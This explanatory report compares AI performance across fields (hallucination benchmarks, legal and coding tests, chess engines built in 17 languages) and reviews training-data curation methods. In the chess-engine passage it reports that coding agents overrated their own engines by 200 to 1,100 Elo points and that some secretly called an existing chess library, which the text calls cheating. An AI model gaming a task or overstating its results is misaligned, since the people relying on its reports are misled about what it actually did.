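The closest thing to a common test across fields is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* tested 36 models on 6,000 questions about business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each answer is a short fact, such as the county where a disputed farm lay in a 1963 Arkansas case, or the version of a Python library that first accepted a certain setting. The models had no search tool and were told that admitting ignorance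 is better than giving a wrong answer.

The test keeps what a model knows apart from how often it guesses. If a model gives c correct, p partly correct and i incorrect answers, and declines to answer a questions, then:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model did not get right. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both had an accuracy of 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. GPT-5 therefore gave a wrong answer to about 49% of all the questions, and Grok 4 to about 39%.

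Models have since improved a great deal. The current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on it, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model of that size can't have stored many of these facts, so a low rate of guessing probably depends more on how developers train a model to handle uncertainty than on the public material it learned from.

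The leading model also depends on the field. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering and the humanities, Grok 4 in health and science, and GPT-5.1 in business. Models' strengths also vary within programming. *ArtificialAnalysis benchmarks*, a post on the forum of the niche programming language Julia, notes that leading models are about equal in most respects but differ widely in knowledge of Julia. The public material on Julia is the same for every AI company, so some of this variation must come from what each one selects, buys or emphasises in training.

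None of this shows whether models know more about software than about law. Artificial Analysis scales the scores separately in each field, from the best model to the worst, so its chart ranks models within each field but doesn't compare fields. Raw scores would not settle the question either, because Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on models from several companies while building the test, to make sure that the final set was hard enough. If models know one field especially well, this procedure removes more of that field's easy questions, and the score understates the field's advantage. The questions also come only from authoritative published sources, so they can't measure the effect of bad advice or unpublished knowledge.

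### Scores that are not comparable

Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall index for each of several professions. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led all six new industry indexes, while the ranking below it varied by field, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. The best score on Artificial Analysis' *Legal Index* is now 64. That score is not comparable with a score for medicine, because Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives each profession a different mix of tests and weights. Only 45% of the Legal Index comes from questions about law. The rest comes from general tests of office work, reasoning and reading long documents, which also count towards other professions' indexes.

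Tests in different fields also use different grading rules. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of command-line work in which a program either passes its checks or fails. In a legal test, three AI judges apply a list of criteria, a judge's vote counts only if the work meets every criterion, and a single serious hallucination reduces the score to zero. HealthBench, the medical test, awards points for each criterion an answer meets. Because of these rules alone, an equally good agent could score much lower in law than in medicine.

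Reliability scores have this problem too. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an agent's reliability depends heavily on the type of task. Public material is unlikely to be the main reason, since the tracker's customer-service benchmark supplies the rules and records that an agent needs. Faults in the tests explain some of the results. Safety and predictability improved for almost every agent when the researchers used only tasks without grading errors. A missing software component had also made agents fail every GAIA task that involved a certain type of spreadsheet.

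*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) traces apparent differences between areas of law to the way models' citations were checked against a database. At first, constitutional law scored perfectly, while family and labour law scored worst. The database contained few citations to the family and labour codes, so the checker rejected genuine ones. The checker also accepted every constitutional citation without looking it up. With a fuller database, 31 of the 35 scores were perfect and the others were at least 0.96 out of 1.

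### Invented references in four research fields

A fairer comparison gives models the same task in every field. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) measured how often models invented references in academic writing. The rate was 26.6% for research on AI and language processing, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science, and 50.1% for structural engineering. The paper attributes these differences to each field's public material. AI researchers post most of their work on open sites, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals with few readers.

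This is what one would expect if openness matters, and it fits the evidence that models recall a fact better when more documents state it. But the study only observed four existing fields, and AI research differs from structural engineering in more than openness, since it is also newer, more popular and more widely discussed online. If the databases used for checking cover engineering less well, some of the "invented" engineering references may be real, as happened with family law.

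Adding astronomy to the comparison would help separate the effect of openness from the effect of volume. Its literature is much smaller than that of biomedicine, but most of it is open. If models invented fewer references in astronomy than in biomedicine, openness would be a more likely cause than the amount of text.

### Other reasons why programming might be ahead

In *Coding Agents Are Outliers*, Haldar gives several reasons why coding agents succeed. Code either works or it doesn't, and an agent finds out at once, whereas a lawyer may wait years to learn whether advice was sound. People who build AI models are programmers, so they notice the faults in their own coding tools and have good reason to fix them. Programmers have also described online their whole way of working, including how they test, review and release software. In many other professions, this knowledge is mostly in experts'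 heads.

Only the last of these reasons concerns public material. Experiments support the argument about feedback. For example, agents completed more chains of programming requests when they learned that verification had failed. Nobody seems to have measured how much coding agents gain from having their developers as users.

Tests also let developers reward models automatically during training, which is much harder to do with legal opinions. Companies rarely disclose how much of this training each field receives. A field's lead could therefore come from years of extra training that was easy to automate.

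Questions may also be harder in one field than in another. Difficulty varies even within law. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the average share of fully correct answers was 44.2% for health law and 14.9% for family law. Models did worse on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities (20.4%) than on the others (29.9%). On a Japanese bar exam, older models invented or misquoted 66.9% of the precedents they mentioned but only 14.8% of the statutes, according to *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026). When results vary this much within one field, the choice of questions can easily determine which of two fields scores higher.

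### Chess engines in 17 languages

Comparing programming languages avoids some of these problems. The amount of public code varies enormously between languages, but agents can run code in all of them, and researchers can set the same task in each and measure the result in the same way.

In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had Claude Code and Codex write chess engines without giving them chess knowledge or technical guidance. The agents built 29 engines from scratch in 17 languages, including Python, Rust, the old business language COBOL, the typesetting language TeX and Brainfuck. They produced at least one working engine in every language. For several languages, including TeX and Brainfuck, the researchers found no earlier public engine of comparable scope.

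A shortage of public code in a language therefore did not stop the agents. But they had plenty of public material on chess programming in general, and they adapted the same basic design to each language. They could also check their work against published counts of the legal moves from standard positions. They had no published answers for playing strength, so they estimated it from too few games in their own matches and overrated their engines by 200 to 1,100 points on Elo, the usual chess rating scale. A few engines called an existing chess library, which was cheating.

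The language still affected the engines' strength. Only engines in mainstream compiled languages, which turn a program into fast machine code, reached 1,900 to 2,100 points. Speed is a better explanation for this than the amount of public code. A faster program can examine more moves in the same time, and Python engines scored below that range despite the enormous amount of public Python code.

Cost is more likely to reflect a lack of examples. A first engine in a mainstream language typically took a handful of prompts and about $2 to $30. In the harder languages, an engine took roughly 25 to 50 prompts and $60 to $480, with much more debugging. But Brainfuck would be laborious even with millions of public examples, as the earlier tests with strange languages suggested. Acher and Jézéquel name six factors they could not separate, including the model's mastery of the language, the budget and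 chance differences between sessions. They had fewer than two engines per language on average, so they do not rank these factors as causes.

### Large software projects

*Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of work on real software, gives a less expected order. It gave 100 proposals for new features from 29 large public projects to 28 agents, made by combining six models with different agent software. New tests checked whether each feature worked. The table shows the average share of those tests that the 28 agents passed.

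| Language | Tests passed | Tasks | Project with the most tasks | Lines of code in that project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 48.5% | 7 | PHP (4) | 2.6 million |
| Rust | 46.3% | 8 | Rust (4) | 2.4 million |
| Python | 31.7% | 25 | CPython (18) | 1.3 million |
| TypeScript | 21.7% | 4 | TypeScript (4) | 2.4 million |
| Go | 13.5% | 18 | Kubernetes (7) | 3.8 million |
| Java | 6.0% | 36 | OpenJDK (14) | 7.7 million |

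The volume of public code does not predict this order. Java has been in wide use since the 1990s, while the first stable version of Rust came out in 2015, so there is almost certainly far more public Java code. The agents still passed nearly eight times as large a share of the tests in Rust as in Java. Cosine's *Benchmarking Specialist Programming Languages*, a company blog post, names Python and JavaScript as the languages that dominate public code and tutorials. TypeScript extends JavaScript, yet no agent fully completed a TypeScript task.

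But the benchmark is not a good test of the idea either, because the projects differ as much as the languages. The Java tasks include 14 from OpenJDK, by far the largest project. Size can't be the only cause, since the TypeScript and Rust compilers are about equally large, but four tasks from one project are too few to judge a whole language by. Peng and colleagues also label the language of each project, not each task. Most of the "Python" tasks come from CPython, the standard program for running Python, and much of its core is written in C.

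Even the order of these languages depends on the measure. If a task counts only when the agent's work passes every test, Python comes first, because the best agent completed 32% of the Python tasks. The best result in C and C++ was 14.3%, or one task out of seven. The order also depends on the software around the model. With Opus 5, Claude Code completed 32% of the Python tasks and none of the C and C++ tasks, while OpenCode completed 8% and 14.3%, respectively.

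An experiment in the same study is more informative about the effect of missing information. Peng and colleagues gave three agents a list of the files in the finished solution and a description of its interfaces, and left the tasks and models unchanged. The best agent went from completing 14% of the tasks to 34%, and the others went from 3% to 25% and from 1% to 17%. Part of the agents' difficulty had been not knowing where in the project to make their changes, and more public code in the same language would not necessarily have helped with that. Ordinary documentation would probably help less than these hints, which came from the finished solution.

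### How much of the gap can be explained?

Nobody can yet say how much of the gap between fields comes from public material. The invented references make public material a plausible cause when a task depends on recalling specific sources, and the experiments with logins and planted documents show that access and quality can change results within a field. But quick checks and the training they allow explain programming's general advantage at least as well. The comparisons between programming languages support this explanation, since agents with reliable checks produced working chess engines even in languages where public examples were scarce.

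There may not be a single share to find, because a good check also removes some of the errors that poor sources cause. Suppose that an agent makes errors in 40% of its tasks with poor sources and in 20% with good ones, and that checks let it correct three quarters of its errors. These invented numbers give the following error rates:

| | Poor sources | Good sources |
|---|---|---|
| Without checks | 40% | 20% |
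| With checks | 10% | 5% |

Better sources reduce the error rate by 20 percentage points without checks, but by only 5 points with checks. Someone who studied lawyers' questions could therefore conclude that sources matter a great deal, while someone who studied programming could conclude that they hardly matter, even if sources had the same effect on the agent's first attempt.

### A study that could settle it

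To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary access, quality and checks independently while keeping the model and tasks the same. They could write 100 tasks each for programming, medicine and law, based on invented software libraries, drugs and local laws. The model could not have learned the answers in training, and the researchers would control every document it could find.

In a legal task, for example, a tenant asks how long a landlord may keep a deposit. Depending on the condition, the agent could open the full statute and court decisions or only their summaries, and the collection would contain only current rules or a mixture of current and superseded ones. The agent would either receive no feedback or be able to submit a draft and learn whether it is right, but not why. The programming and medical tasks would vary in the same three ways, with the same kind of feedback.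 Agents would therefore work without the usual programming tests in half of the conditions, and in the other half they would have a check on legal answers that is normally unavailable.

Three choices with two options each give eight conditions. With 300 tasks and five runs per condition, each model would complete 12,000 runs, enough to measure consistency as well as accuracy. The researchers should also record how often an agent gives a wrong answer when it could have answered "I don't know". Before the test, experts with full access to the documents would try the tasks so that the researchers could match the difficulty of the tasks across fields.

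If programming stayed ahead when all three conditions were equal, something else would have to explain the remaining gap, such as what the model learned before the test. To test the effect of training, researchers could take a small open model, give one copy extra reward training in programming and another the same amount in law, and repeat the experiment. They could also vary the training corpus this way, but that would cost much more.

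Researchers would still need to combine the results with a survey of how often agents encounter bad sources in real work. If an outdated statute lowered accuracy by 20 points, but only one legal question in ten involved one, outdated statutes would lower overall accuracy in law by about two points.

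## Does curating the training data help, and what does it discard?

Developers can choose which parts of the web a model learns from. Most use a quality filter, a classifier that scores documents and drops the low-scoring ones before training. When computing power is limited, filtering improves a model's results on standard tests. But a typical filter doesn't check facts, and it can remove most of the text.

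### How a quality filter works

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a widely used filter called the DCLM classifier. They started with 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used simple rules to remove spam, repetitive pages and duplicates.

They then trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of AI-generated responses to instructions, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that these examples are mostly instructions, questions and answers, unlike the prose of an encyclopedia or a book.

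The classifier scores each document from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles the good examples, and developers drop every document below a chosen threshold. Li and colleagues kept the top 10%, which meant a threshold of about 0.018, according to *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025). A page could therefore pass even if the classifier rated it far more like the random pages than the good ones. After all the steps, 3.8 trillion tokens remained, or 1.6% of the original collection.

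The researchers chose this filter for its test results. A model with 7 billion weights trained on the filtered text scored 41.0 on average across 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The score fell to 35.7 when they used Wikipedia articles as the good examples instead, and to 38.7 when they kept the top 20% of documents. In a smaller test, adding Wikipedia, books, research papers and other trusted sources to the filtered text lowered the score slightly. "Quality" here means usefulness for these 22 tasks, few of which depend on rare or specialised facts.

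### Why good style isn't the same as correctness

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, express an ideal classifier's score as a formula. If p_good is how common a kind of document is among the good examples, and p_web is how common it is on the web, then:

score = p_good / (p_good + p_web)

Suppose that friendly explanations make up 20% of the good examples and 1% of the web, while reference entries make up 30% of each. The explanations score 0.95 and the reference entries score 0.5, even though reference entries are more common among the good examples. The formula gives higher scores to documents that are unlike the rest of the web, whether or not they are true.

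When Nait Saada and colleagues filtered training data more strictly, their models generally answered more school science questions correctly but often became worse at predicting the text of the good examples themselves. The researchers conclude that the filter's score mostly reflects similarity of style or subject.

A clear, friendly answer that recommends the Linux setting tcp_tw_recycle could therefore score higher than a terse notice that Linux has removed it. Newer filters may have the same weakness. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes one that rates documents on writing, coherence, completeness and safety, but not accuracy, and drops any that score too low on even one measure. It reduced a collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion.

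### What filters discard

Some pages below the threshold are useful. Pan and colleagues found ElephantBench's rare facts and conflicting accounts in such pages. Dropping them would leave fewer documents from which a model could learn these facts. To measure the loss, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the discarded pages and test both versions on facts like these.

Filters for harmful text can also discard text worth keeping. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four such filters on sentences from Common Crawl. One was a list of sexual terms that developers had used to clean the C4 training corpus. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Two annotators would have kept 88.5%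 of the flagged sentences they read, although the researchers had deliberately chosen many on which the automated systems disagreed. The paper also cites earlier evidence that such lists remove the work of sex educators, so a model may lose sound health information.

*Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the C4 list also removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that most toxic text remained after quality filtering, so a quality filter cannot replace a harm filter.

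### Could developers do without a filter?

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a random sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The filtered versions gave better results when computing power was limited. Once the models were large enough and had trained for long enough, the unfiltered sample beat all five. Adding pages of randomly shuffled words even improved some models.

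Few developers could act on this result soon. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full 240 trillion tokens might beat training on fairly loosely filtered data once the training run reaches about 10³⁰ calculations. That is roughly 90 million times as many as the largest standard training run in the DCLM benchmark, which uses about 10²².

The researchers mainly measured how well the models predicted other text, which is a poor guide to whether a model avoids common errors, because if most pages repeat an error, a model that repeats it will predict those pages better. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that false text could do harm if it looks just like good text, but say they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl.

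Faulty code often looks like good code. For example, an app with an empty TrustManager resembles one that checks certificates properly. General quality scores are unlikely to catch such faults, but a filter designed to find them can help, as Improta and colleagues showed when they used a static analyser to clean a model's training data. Medicine and law have no equally easy way to detect a wrong dose or an overruled case across billions of pages.

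Curators can also select documents by how long their content stays valid. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) reports that this substantially affects a model's test results. But such a filter could drop a short-lived news item announcing a change in the law and keep an older textbook that the change made wrong.

### Rewriting discarded pages

Developers can have a model rewrite weak pages instead of dropping them. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, to work out each page's purpose and then write a better version. They kept the top 10% of the rewritten pages and mixed them with the best original ones. About 82% of the added text came from pages that the usual filter would have dropped.

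For a model with 7 billion weights, the mixture raised the average score on the 22 tasks from 42.0 to 44.5. Selecting from twice as many original pages raised it only to 42.5. In tests with smaller models, however, training on rewritten text alone gave lower average scores than training on the best original pages.

A rewritten page may also lose information. Yu and Xiong trained a small model to rewrite pages, rewarding it for improving the text while keeping the original meaning, structure and approximate length. Its rewrites preserved 95% of the key points and omitted up to 92% fewer than earlier methods that relied on instructions alone. Adding the rewrites to the training data improved the average score by 14.5% for a model with 400 million weights but by only 3.7% for one with 2.8 billion.

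These studies judged the rewritten text mainly by test scores and by how closely it matched its source. Neither measure shows whether the source was right. A faithful rewrite of a bad tuning guide still gives bad advice, and it may do more harm than the original because the clearer version is more likely to pass the quality filter.

### Generating study material from trusted sources

Developers who already have a reliable set of documents can train a model to recall them better. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model generate strategies for studying each document, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a new fact to a familiar one, and then use them to write new training text. They trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on about 4 billion words of this text and compared the results with those of simpler methods.

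| Training method | Questions on obscure Wikipedia facts | Questions on company finances |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Repeating the documents | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrasing them | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generating questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| No extra training, but the right document supplied | 65.9% | 44.4% |

Restating a fact in varied ways helped far more than repeating the same page. Active Reading nearly matched giving the model the right document on the Wikipedia questions, but supplying the document still worked much better on the financial questions, many of which require calculation or reasoning. The model was given the right document in the test, whereas an agent would first have to find it.

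The model also recalled less when the researchers added study material from other Wikipedia articles. They largely solved this by making larger adjustments to the weights and mixing in more ordinary training text. They then generated a trillion tokens from 6 million Wikipedia articles. The resulting model answered factual questions better than the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which is about 50 times its size.

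Active Reading could suit a hospital or law firm with a well-maintained library. But the hospital would have to repeat the training whenever a guideline changed. The method would also teach an outdated guideline just as thoroughly as a current one.

### Training on secure code and server scripts

In *GENSIAC*, Li, Grella and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CodeLlama, an open coding model, to recognise nine weaknesses in scripts that set up servers, such as a password written into the script or a database that accepts connections from the whole internet. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of weaknesses it finds with the share of its flags that are correct, rose from about 0.3 to between 0.77 and 0.86. GPT-4 without this training scored at most 0.59.

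The experiment shows that good examples can teach a model about server settings, but it doesn't show how many bad settings the model had learned from public scripts. Even when a model recognises a weakness, it often can't fix it without more information, such as where a company stores its passwords.

Fine-tuning a model on secure code can remove some weaknesses but introduce others. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) had models complete ten partial programs in each of four languages. They fine-tuned four of the models on secure examples and used a static analyser to find weaknesses in the code. The total severity of those weaknesses fell by 76% to 83%, depending on the model, but new types of weakness appeared in 7.5% to 15% of the 40 combinations of program and language.

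Some of the new weaknesses came from the protections. For example, a model might check a user's input with a search pattern that takes extremely long on certain text, so an attacker could send that text to tie up the server.

The large reductions may not carry over to other programs, because the training examples included secure completions of the ten test programs. The researchers also tried a method that needed fewer resources, in which each model wrote its own security instructions and then followed them. This reduced severity by 53% to 69%, but new weaknesses appeared in 12.5% to about 33% of the combinations.

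### Models trained only on openly licensed text

Developers can also select text by its licence. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, including research papers, court decisions, government documents, software and posts from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. They used it to train two models with 7 billion weights, both called Comma. These did about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computation but without restricting the text by licence.

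Comma was stronger at programming and academic exam questions, and weaker at questions about everyday situations. This fits the collection, which has plenty of code and scholarship but few personal blogs or hobby sites.

Openly licensed text can therefore support a capable small model in subjects where there is a lot of it. But Llama 1 and Llama 2 date from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show that such text would be enough for a leading model today. Selecting by licence also can't remove Stack Overflow's faulty snippets, because they have the same licence as the good ones.

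### What curation can't add

All these methods start with existing documents. If journals publish only the trials in which a useless drug happened to look good, a developer could filter those papers, rewrite them clearly and generate a thousand study exercises from them. A model trained on that material would reliably repeat the false finding that the drug works.

Licensing deals with publishers can add closed articles, but not the trials that nobody published.

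### Fewer public questions and more AI-written text

Programmers used to record much of their practical knowledge by asking and answering questions in public. Stack Overflow users asked around 200,000 questions a month at the site's peak in 2014, but only a few thousand a month by the end of 2025, according to the site's public data.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) examines how much of the early decline in Stack Overflow activity was due to ChatGPT. It compares Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. The drop was larger for the most widely used programming languages,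 which ChatGPT handled best.

This is good evidence that chatbots caused part of the decline, but it can't explain the whole fall since 2014, most of which happened outside the six months studied. The researchers found no clear change in the quality of posts, as measured by users' votes, so the site seems to have lost useful questions along with trivial ones.

The loss probably matters little for old problems that have many public answers. It matters more for problems with new libraries, which models know less well. An agent may solve such a problem by running code until something works, but the solution usually stays in a private conversation or company project where other agents can't find it.

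Meanwhile, AI writes a growing share of the text that people do publish. Yu and Xiong cite research in which models deteriorated quickly, losing rare knowledge among other things, when each was trained on the previous one's output. If each round of rewriting kept 95% of the facts and nobody added any back, only about 60% would remain after ten rounds (0.95¹⁰). Including human-written text in the training data can restore some of the lost facts, which may be why rewritten pages helped only alongside originals.

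Quality filters may let AI-written text through. The DCLM classifier was trained on AI-generated responses as examples of good writing, so it could give higher scores to pages that resemble them. This would matter more for a new collection than it did for the original, which contains only pages from before 2023.

Research archives face a similar problem. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) calls the limit a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little content. *Times Higher Education* reports that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October. The limit may eventually slow the growth, but it applies equally to careful and careless papers.
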